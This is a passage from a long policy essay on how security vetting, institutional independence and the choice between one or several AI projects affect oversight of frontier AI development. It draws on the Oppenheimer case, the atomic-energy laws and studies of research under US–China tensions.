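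Stix and colleagues noted that many of the same concerns would remain if the state merged with or softly nationalised the companies. They also recommended that companies restrict the strongest internal systems to staff who need them, possibly with security clearances, because anyone with access could misuse the system. Limiting who can use a powerful model can therefore make it safer, although faults are harder to find when information about the model's behaviour is restricted.

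For staff, classification differs from company secrecy mainly in the penalty for disclosure and in who can lift the restrictions. In a classified project, telling a journalist that a model has behaved dangerously could be a crime even if the conversation revealed nothing about how to build the model. And while OpenAI could drop its exit terms on its own, only the government could release a laboratory's staff from classification.

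## How security vetting decides who may do the work

The officials who grant security clearances decide who can work on a secret project, and they have real spies to guard against. But a scientist who needs a clearance to keep a job has to think about how those officials will view a friendship, a foreign colleague or an unpopular opinion.

### From application to withdrawal

In the United States, a government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor anyone applying for a security clearance, and the applicant must normally be a US citizen. Agencies can give a foreigner with rare skills limited access, but not to Top Secret material. The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against official records and, for higher clearance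 levels, interview the applicant and people who know them. Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph test. A Top Secret case took roughly eight months on average in 2024.

An official called an adjudicator then applies 13 guidelines, including ones on allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, mental health, crime and the handling of protected information. Debts and foreign relatives count because someone could use them to pressure the applicant. Most problems don't lead to automatic refusal. The adjudicator considers how serious and recent the problem is and whether the applicant was honest about it, and any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

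Disagreement with government policy is not a listed ground for denying a security clearance, but the grounds have changed with the politics of the time. President Eisenhower's 1953 order included "sexual perversion", which officials used for decades to exclude gay people. President Clinton prohibited discrimination by sexual orientation in clearance decisions in August 1995.

Clearance holders used to face a new investigation every five or ten years. Automated systems now check criminal, financial and other records continuously. Holders must also report foreign travel, close foreign contacts and approaches from journalists who want classified information. If the agency has a concern, it can suspend access at once, and the person may be unable to work while the case is open.

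### Limits on appeal

An agency that refuses or withdraws a clearance normally has to give its reasons in writing, as far as secrecy allows. Under Clinton's 1995 order, the person can bring a lawyer, ask for the documents, reply, and appeal to a panel whose members come mostly from outside the security field. Contractors' employees can usually also get a hearing before an administrative judge, partly because of a case brought by William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who lost his clearance in 1953 on the word of informants he never met. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that neither Congress nor the president had authorised revoking a clearance in this way.

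All these appeals stay inside the executive branch, and an agency head can withhold them by certifying that they would endanger national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals cannot judge whether a clearance refusal was justified. The justices added that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". Judges sometimes hear claims that withdrawing a clearance violated the Constitution, but they disagree about how much of such a claim they may review.

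Trump has openly used clearances against critics. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the cybersecurity agency CISA who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The same order suspended clearances at Krebs's employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, and he resigned within days. In December 2025 a federal judge provisionally blocked the government from revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, because officials had skipped the usual individual review. Zaid was able to fight the decision because he was a lawyer with his own practice, whereas an engineer at a company like SentinelOne would depend on an employer with its own reasons to settle quietly.

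### Exclusion, avoidance and silence

Vetting can keep people out of a project, discourage others from applying, and make people who already have a clearance avoid controversy. Official statistics cover only refusals and withdrawals. They can't include a physicist who never applied or an adviser who decided not to write a critical memo, so researchers have to look for those effects in other ways.

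Excluding someone can itself damage security. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, had worked on American military projects during the Second World War. He lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties and lived under restrictions until 1955, when he left for China, where he became a leader of its missile programme. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that researchers who are now denied government grants because of their affiliations keep their ideas and have a reason to seek money elsewhere, possibly from a foreign rival.

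### Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb

J. Robert Oppenheimer is the best-known person to lose a security clearance after giving unwelcome advice. After the war he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. When the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, some officials and physicists wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful.

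The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and all eight members present advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly because nobody yet had a design that would clearly work. They also recommended more work on ordinary atomic weapons. Six members, including Oppenheimer, added that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it an evil thing and proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

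Truman rejected the advice in January 1950. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and the United States tested it the next year. Oppenheimer later said the design was so technically sweet that nobody could argue against pursuing it. By then, however, several Air Force officers and Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953, distrusted him.

### The charges and the hearing

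In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while they investigated. On 23 December the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent Oppenheimer the charges. Almost all of them concerned Communist friends, relatives and causes from before and during the war. The last accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman decided to pursue it, and of discouraging other scientists from working on it.

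Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly as a consultant, but he asked for a hearing. It ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954 before a board of three, who had first spent a week reading the FBI's file with the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when classified matters came up. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's telephone, listened to his calls with his lawyers, and passed what it learned to the commission.

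The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his disregard for security rules, susceptibility to influence, lack of candour, and "disturbing" conduct over the hydrogen bomb. They thought his lack of enthusiasm for the bomb had slowed the recruitment of other scientists. On 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the commission upheld the result 4–1. That majority relied on his character and associations, and said he had been entitled to his opinion on the bomb.

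### Did the system punish his advice?

The security case against Oppenheimer rested mainly on a lie he had told Army security. In early 1943 his friend Haakon Chevalier told him that an engineer they knew could pass information to Soviet officials. Oppenheimer refused but waited months before reporting the conversation, and then invented a story about approaches to three people. He withheld Chevalier's name until General Groves ordered him to give it. At the hearing he admitted the lie and said he had been an idiot. A security officer could reasonably object to trusting someone who had misled an espionage investigation, and Oppenheimer had seen Chevalier as recently as December 1953.

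Still, officials had known the essentials of this for years. Groves kept Oppenheimer on, and the commission, with Strauss voting, cleared him again in 1947. The legal standard had become stricter by 1954, and Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the law as he then understood it. But the stricter standard doesn't explain why Nichols included Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb in the charges, or why two board members held his lack of enthusiasm for the bomb against him.

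None of the advisory committee members who joined Oppenheimer in opposing the crash programme lost a clearance over it, and Rabi succeeded him as chairman. So giving advice that Strauss considered bad was not enough to end a career. The most convincing explanation is that Oppenheimer's opponents wanted to end his influence because of his advice, and that his past gave them the grounds. A clearance system can punish dissent selectively in this way without listing it as an offence, because most people's files contain something that can be used against them.

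The effect on other scientists is harder to establish. Hundreds of staff at Los Alamos signed a protest, which suggests that cleared people could still object in public. But they were protesting as a group about a colleague's treatment, and nobody knows how many advisers later softened recommendations that only a few officials would read.

On 16 December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer because the process had been unfair and the commission had failed to follow its own rules. She did not reconsider whether he deserved a clearance. The commission had relied heavily on Oppenheimer's lie about Chevalier, so the Los Alamos National Laboratory goes too far in saying that the 1954 decision had nothing to do with security violations. Oppenheimer had been dead for 55 years when Granholm acted, so her order could correct the record but not restore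 his influence over policy.

### The NIH investigations

Modern studies can measure on a larger scale how security investigations affect scientists, though mostly in unclassified research. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the cases made public involved 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned China. Some of the scientists lost their grants or jobs.

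*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 established life scientists in the United States who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change after 2018 from the other's. This removes lasting differences between the groups, such as the higher productivity of scientists with Chinese co-authors.

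Citations fell in both groups, because newer papers have had less time to collect them. The average fell by 0.96 on a logarithmic scale for scientists with Chinese co-authors and by 0.87 for the others, a gap of about 9%. The gap was about 10% after adjusting for earlier productivity and Asian heritage. The number of papers in PubMed, a medical database, fell by only about 2%. The 214 scientists known to be under investigation were too few to explain the effect, which was no larger at universities with publicly reported cases. Many of the affected scientists must therefore have been people nobody had accused.

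Interviews with 12 scientists help explain the result. Two had lost NIH funding for several years. Others had given up projects with Chinese colleagues because a paperwork mistake could bring intense scrutiny, and some had lost access to equipment and students they relied on. Scientists of Chinese heritage felt these effects more strongly.

The study can't show whether the scientists did weaker work or whether colleagues became reluctant to cite them. It also can't separate the effect of the NIH investigations from everything else that soured relations with China in 2018. The pandemic also complicates the estimate, although the gap opened in 2019, before it began. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) concluded that political tension had affected US–Chinese collaboration more than the pandemic did. The estimate doesn't include any benefit from the investigations, such as preventing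 the theft of US research.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to combat economic espionage. It investigated about 150 academics and criminally charged two dozen, often over undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021. By the time prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, his research group had dispersed. The department retired the Initiative's name in early 2022. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an opinion piece by the editor of the *Science* journals, argued that the Initiative had found very little evidence of stolen trade secrets.

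*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. Most of those avoiding grants said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to avoid applying.

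These percentages are probably too high for the whole population because, as Xie and colleagues warned, frightened scientists had more reason to answer the survey. Those who thought about leaving also did not necessarily leave. Publication records show more scientists returning to China after 2018, but the number had been climbing steadily for years and was small compared with the number who stayed. The survey is better evidence that some people avoid applying than that security rules drove many out of the country.

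### Foreign staff in AI laboratories

A citizenship rule would probably remove many people from the AI companies, but outsiders can't say how many. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that figures for individual companies are not public. It cites a Georgetown University research centre's estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. The estimate includes naturalised citizens, who can hold a clearance, and Americans who studied abroad. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) reports that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI start-ups.

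Moving a laboratory into a classified project would exclude more of its staff than an export control would. Export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, but a clearance normally requires citizenship, which usually takes another five years. Export controls can still be broad. The June 2026 directive shut out Anthropic's own foreign staff for over two weeks. The Information, a technology news site, reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at all US laboratories from frontier models, until the industry objected.

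Current policy is milder. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told security agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships could include help with vetting personnel, but the memorandum does not require companies to accept that help or require their staff to hold clearances.

Just Security proposed matching security checks to each person's access. For most employees, this would mean little more than checking their immigration status and government watch lists. People testing unreleased models would face questions about foreign contacts, and the few who could copy model weights or disable safeguards would face something closer to a clearance investigation. This seems much better than a ban by nationality, but it could still weaken safety work. Chinese nationals would probably have to stay out of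 some tests of whether a model can help build weapons, because US policy is to deny them licences for military technical data.

The proposal could also harm anyone wrongly suspected. The government could withhold its counterintelligence evidence from the company and give it only a recommendation, which would avoid a California law that lets employees see some background reports. An employee would then struggle to answer the accusation, much as Oppenheimer's lawyer struggled with documents he couldn't read. Many foreign employees on work visas have only 60 days to find another sponsor if they lose their jobs, so they have strong reasons to avoid trouble even before any security official is involved.

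Vetting can also keep out independent experts the government wants. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring outside AI specialists into government during a crisis. One of the more flexible hiring routes excludes employees of for-profit companies, where much of the expertise lies.

### The theft of Google's AI secrets

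The clearest case for vetting is the theft committed by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. From May 2022 he copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files in their later indictment. While still at Google he founded a company in China, and he circulated a document promising to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He also had an intern use his badge so that he would appear to be at the office.

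A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

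A citizenship requirement would have kept Ding away from the files, but it would also have excluded every loyal colleague who was not a citizen. Export rules based on nationality would not have stopped him, because he had become a permanent resident in 2021, the year before the thefts began. Clearance rules would also have required him to report foreign travel and outside business, but he hid his Chinese companies from Google and could have hidden them from the government too.

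Clearances do not stop every insider either. Jack Teixeira, an American-born member of the Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Both men had legitimate access to the systems they took information from. A laboratory could limit that kind of theft by giving fewer people access to its most valuable files and checking quickly when anyone copies them, whatever their nationality.

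## How rival institutions survive or lose their independence

Officials can end an adviser's influence by withdrawing a clearance, as they did with Oppenheimer. An institution is harder to remove, and it can keep pressing an objection after the person who first raised it has gone. Its ability to contradict the people in command depends mostly on five things:

- a budget that those people can't cut off;
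- legal standing, meaning a right to exist, be consulted or go to court without their permission;
- direct access to information, so that it doesn't rely on what they choose to pass on;
- enough expertise to judge that information;
- leaders whom they can't easily dismiss.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, is largely independent of the president because Congress sets its budget and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves for 15 years. But intelligence agencies have long resisted giving it information, which limits what its auditors can find out about secret programmes.

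Between autumn 1945 and August 1946, Congress had to decide how much independence from the Army to give the new managers of the atomic bomb.

### The May-Johnson bill and the McMahon Act

General Groves expected Congress to accept the Army's plan for atomic energy. Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *Liminal 1946* that military lawyers drafted the plan in the last weeks of the war, with help from the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The resulting May-Johnson bill, introduced in October 1945, proposed nine part-time commissioners and a full-time administrator with wide powers over nuclear research. Serving military officers could hold any of these posts. According to the American Physical Society, the penalties for breaking the bill's secrecy rules were up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

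Many Manhattan Project scientists lobbied against the bill, arguing that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that the bomb needed international control. Scientists in Chicago enlisted the law professor Edward Levi. In a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum, he objected to a bill that "would constitute a judgement as to how research can be best carried out". TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown.

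The scientists were divided over the bill, which Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence at first supported. But its opponents had advantages that people in a secret project usually lack. The war was over, so they could return to universities, and the Smyth Report let them argue about policy without revealing secrets. They also found an ally in Brien McMahon, a first-term senator who wanted to make atomic energy his issue.

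President Truman withdrew his support for the Army's bill, partly because it made the commissioners too independent of him. He could have removed them only on narrow grounds, so officers running the agency might have escaped an elected president's control. Protecting an agency's leaders from dismissal therefore does not always guard against military power.

McMahon introduced a replacement bill on 20 December 1945. According to the Department of Energy, Groves opposed it because he considered it too weak on security and because it gave control to a civilian commission. In February 1946 Groves leaked to the press that a Soviet defector, Igor Gouzenko, had exposed a spy ring in Canada. Wellerstein writes that Groves had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important and wasn't very worried himself, but that the leak badly hurt the campaign against secrecy. Senators then gave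 the armed forces a formal role and created the legal category of "restricted data" for atomic secrets. The House of Representatives added FBI investigations and the death penalty.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's first bill, December 1945 | Act signed 1 August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time; could be serving officers | Five full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians |
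| Removal by the president | On narrow grounds | At any time | For inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Role of the armed forces | Officers could run the agency | No formal place in running it | A Military Liaison Committee with a route of appeal to the president; an officer heads the weapons division |
| Secrecy | Up to ten years in prison | Open basic research | Restricted data, FBI checks, and death or life imprisonment for the gravest offences |

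### What civilian control changed

The armed forces lost management of the bomb programme and, for a few years, custody of the bombs. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the Truman administration feared premature military use, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept almost the entire stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military held nearly every weapon, though it still needed the president's authority to use one. Civilian custody lasted only as long as presidents wanted it, because the Act had always let them transfer the weapons to the military.

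Secrecy changed much less. At its first meeting, in November 1946, the AEC adopted the Army's declassification system. The law still covers privately produced atomic information, and the government used that power as recently as 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021). David Lilienthal, the first chairman, had hoped to run a fairly liberal agency, but Wellerstein thinks he ended up doing almost the opposite.

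Part of the pressure for secrecy came from elected politicians. In 1948 the physicist Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, complained in a letter to Lilienthal that the AEC was reluctant to do anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces" (quoted in Hewlett and Duncan's official AEC history, *Atomic Shield*). The following year, politicians learned that a Communist graduate student held an AEC fellowship for unclassified research. Congress responded by requiring FBI investigations of all such fellows, whether or not they would see secrets.

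The rule protecting commissioners from dismissal has also proved weaker in practice than its wording suggests. The same grounds for removal apply to members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without citing any of them.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The 1946 Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers, and it later gained a say over the AEC's spending. Neither the generals nor the president could dismiss its members.

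The committee sometimes used this power to restrain the armed forces. In late 1960 some members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. They found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with a single American sentry between the pilots and the weapons. The committee pressed for electronic locks, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for nuclear weapons in Europe despite military resistance. An ordinary committee would probably have had neither the clearances to see the problem nor a weapons scientist to suggest a solution.

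Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sometimes pushed for more weapons than the Atomic Energy Commission or its scientific advisers wanted. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, lobbied Truman hard for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Its former staff director, William Borden, later accused J. Robert Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent. The committee also promoted nuclear power while overseeing its safety. Critics complained about this conflict for years, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. The committee was independent of the armed forces, but its members were themselves enthusiastic about nuclear technology, and secrecy meant that few outsiders could challenge them.

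### A second weapons laboratory

Edward Teller left Los Alamos in 1951, complaining that the laboratory was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, and campaigned for a rival laboratory. Oppenheimer's advisory committee thought a second laboratory would divide scarce talent. The AEC resisted until the Air Force began exploring a laboratory of its own and the Joint Committee supported Teller. The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Two months later, Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device without Livermore's help.

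Livermore's first two tests failed in 1953, but it later established its reputation with a small warhead for the Navy's Polaris missiles. The competition had a technical benefit because each laboratory had experts with security clearances and a motive to find faults in the other's designs. The laboratories have continued to review each other's warheads since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

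The rivalry did much less to encourage doubts about whether to build the weapons. In June 1957, when Eisenhower was considering a halt to nuclear tests, Teller and Lawrence told him that more testing would produce "clean" bombs with little fallout. That November, Eisenhower set up a scientific advisory committee in the White House, which gave him expert advice from outside the weapons laboratories. The United States stopped testing for nearly three years from late 1958.

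Livermore competed with Los Alamos, but neither was independent of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC paid for both laboratories, and the University of California ran both under contract. The AEC could have stopped work on a weapon at both.

### The case for a single AI project

Supporters of a single AI project argue, as Aschenbrenner did, that competing companies won't slow down for safety. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) gives the example of a front-runner that could lose the race by pausing to test new safeguards.

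*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much the lead matters. In one version, two teams know each other's strength. L is the leader's advantage, and S is the chance that the leader's precautions make its system safe. E is how much the follower dislikes the leader winning, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Each unit of precaution reduces a team's speed by one unit.

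The follower can overtake by cutting its own precautions to just below S − L, which gives it an expected payoff of about S − L. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − E) × S, which it prefers only while S is no greater than L/E. L/E, up to a maximum of 1, is therefore the most caution the leader can take without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

Suppose the nearest rival is another American company, with L = 0.1 and E = 0.25. The leader can then set S as high as 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the American companies merge and the nearest rival is a Chinese project, with L = 0.4 and E = 0.5, the chance falls to 20%. But if China responds by halving the gap, the chance returns to 60%. These numbers are invented, and real safety work doesn't always slow a project down, but the calculation shows how much this argument for merging depends on China's response.

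The second argument is security, because a government could bring its own security services and vetting to a single site. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and insider theft, but not a capable state.

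The third argument is that a single project would be easier to stop. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that a halt would require coordination among fewer developers, and that central managers could apply safeguards everywhere and limit the spread of dangerous models. Yet they, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, oppose a US national project. They expect superintelligence built on the current path to cause human extinction by default, and they rate a national project's risks of war, loss of control and authoritarian rule as high. They would rather build an international system that could halt the work everywhere.

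### The case for several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the same arguments in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note. They agreed that merging would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project can race each other, and regulation can slow several companies at once. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

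It is unclear whether merging American AI projects would widen the country's lead over China. Pooling all the computing power should speed up the work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might also centralise, or try to obstruct the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If politicians had justified the project as a race against China, pausing it would be politically harder, even with a large lead. This weakens the claim that a single project is easier to stop, because its leaders would still have to want to stop it.

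Hadshar and Davidson thought a single project's model weights would be harder to steal but more tempting to thieves. Thieves would have fewer systems to attack, though a very large project might still have as many staff and buildings to protect. They expected centralisation to protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which would have the means and the motive to try harder. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

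Their main objection was that a single project would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose misconduct. It would be easier for the project's leaders to keep the best systems for themselves, and for someone to give those systems a hidden loyalty to one person or group. Congress could require the project to sell access and accept outside checks, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so officials could later drop them.

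Hadshar and Davidson concluded that centralisation was probably bad on balance, but called this guess "very uncertain". They said they could be wrong if only one project could be made secure, if regulators failed to restrain competing companies, or if China lacked the chips to speed up. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it much higher, as Barnett and Scher do, has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for coordination, if centralisation would provide it.

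Staff at OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court during the disputes of 2026, which is some evidence that rivals can check power. This check has limits, though, because OpenAI as a company made its own deal with the Pentagon.

### Investor-owned companies

Under Bostrom's alternative, open global investment, one or more companies would develop AI, and people and governments around the world could invest in them. The host government would still regulate these companies, and could block an unsafe product or shut down work on more advanced models. But it would promise not to nationalise them or impose special punitive taxes. To make that promise harder to break, the companies could put data centres in several countries. They could also give foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would run only while enough of those governments approved.

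Bostrom argues that ordinary property and company law is more reliable than a new institution designed in a hurry. Wide ownership would also give wealthy and politically powerful people a personal reason to oppose a takeover. This resembles Friedberg's explanation of why American business resisted state control in the early Cold War. The company and the government would each hold a kind of veto. Foreign rivals could share the profits instead of competing.

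He also challenges the assumption that public ownership would be fairer, since an American national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the Gini coefficients, which range from 0 when everyone owns the same amount to 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

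That comparison is more persuasive about profits than about control. A small shareholder can't inspect a laboratory or stop a training run, and in one version of Bostrom's plan some founders' shares carry 1,000 votes each. He would like voting power to be widely spread, but the model doesn't guarantee it. The keys would also require an American government to accept that foreigners could switch off its most important technology.

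Anthropic's partial success in court supports the legal part of Bostrom's argument. But Bostrom acknowledges that very fast progress could outpace ordinary regulation. Company and government might then have to work unusually closely, either with officials inside the laboratory or through a formal partnership. Each side's veto would weaken as they worked more closely together.

### An allied partnership

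Haydn Belfield proposed a public-private partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI companies. He compared it with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and receive different levels of access. He ranked this allied project against private and national ones on seven criteria. It came first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second for security (behind a national project) and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

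Belfield thought the US government was more likely to make decisions itself and consult its partners than to share decisions with them by consensus, majority vote or votes weighted by funding. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect the site and vet the staff. Allies would have to rely on raising objections and threatening to leave. The Netherlands has leverage because it makes essential chip-making machines, and Taiwan has leverage because it makes the chips. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection, so Belfield doubted that they could support a rival project.

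Britain's experience after the Second World War shows how insecure a partner's position may be. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to share atomic work and to keep doing so after Japan's defeat. The McMahon Act ended most of that cooperation. McMahon later said he would have written it differently if he had known about the agreements. Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

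Belfield's later stages would make leaving the partnership harder. Once it was working well, it could absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chip-makers might eventually sell their best AI chips only to the partnership. That would reduce racing, but a company or ally that left would have no advanced chips and no other frontier project to join.

### The number of projects and who commands them

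A country can have several laboratories that all answer to one customer. Bostrom notes that American defence companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman are private, but the government is their main buyer. The government also controls their clearances and exports, limits foreign ownership and stations its employees in their factories. Having several suppliers can strengthen the customer's position, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

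A single project can have several governing bodies. Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964, ran one network from Washington. Its member countries voted in proportion to their investment and use in one body and had one vote each in a separate assembly, and some decisions needed a large majority. An AI project could divide authority similarly, though a commander could ignore a governing body that had no independent experts or couldn't see classified results.

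Forethought describes two arrangements that combine central and separate control. In one, a central project would train and test the basic models, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. In the other, several companies would continue to build models but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. The companies would keep their own staff, money and right to sue. But if an intelligence agency gave the approvals and kept its reasons secret, the decision to train such a model would still be under security command.

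## How authoritarian states direct the scientists they depend on

In a democracy, a scientist with an objection can take it to courts, legislatures, journalists or a rival employer. Authoritarian rulers control or suppress most of these, but they still need people who can design missiles and train AI models. These experts can worry rulers because they understand the work better than the rulers do and other governments would like to hire them.

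### The loyalty-competence model

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a dictator who chooses how competent a vizier, or chief minister, to appoint. An enemy who wants to overthrow the dictator later seeks the vizier's help. The vizier has to judge whether the plot would succeed, and a more competent vizier judges better. He then decides whether to betray the dictator, who will punish him for it if the plot fails.

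A competent vizier is risky for a dictator because he can tell when betrayal is likely to succeed. In a simplified example with invented numbers, half of all plots would succeed with the vizier's help. He gains 10 from joining a plot that succeeds, loses 20 from joining one that fails, and gets 0 for staying loyal. If he can't tell strong plots from weak ones, he expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 from betrayal, so he stays loyal. If he judges each plot correctly with probability q, joining a plot he thinks is strong is worth 10q − 20(1 − q) on average. This is positive when q is above 2/3, so the dictator is safe only if the vizier is right no more than two-thirds of the time.

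A weaker dictator has to appoint a less able vizier. If 60% of plots would succeed, the limit on q falls to about 57%. In the original case, a payment of 4 for staying loyal would raise the limit to 80%, but only if the vizier trusts the dictator to pay. Punishment has a similar weakness, since it deters the vizier only if he expects the dictator to survive. Egorov and Sonin concluded that insecure dictators tend to appoint loyal mediocrities.

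Scott Gehlbach, a political scientist, credits them with the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. One of the two called it a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), saying that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) offers another reason for the trade-off. Able subordinates have better prospects if the ruler falls, so they have less reason to protect him.

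Few scientists could overthrow a ruler, so the model applies to research only indirectly. It suggests that a ruler can safely employ brilliant scientists if a loyal official supervises them and they have nowhere else to go. It also suggests that he will tolerate independent minds more readily in fields he urgently needs, and where he can see for himself whether the work succeeded.

### Beria and the Soviet bomb

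On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the Soviet atomic project under a Special Committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. The physicist Igor Kurchatov, scientific director since 1943, ran the research. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history in English, describes a project that had first claim on the country's resources and used prisoners to dig mines and build plants.

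Beria distrusted the scientists but couldn't judge their work, so he could check it only by asking other physicists or comparing it with the American designs that Klaus Fuchs and other spies had supplied. The physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but they first tested a copy of the American bomb, which they already knew would work, and didn't test their own until 1951. Beria's caution was reasonable for an official whose life might depend on the result, but it shows how fear can lead an organisation to favour copying over invention.

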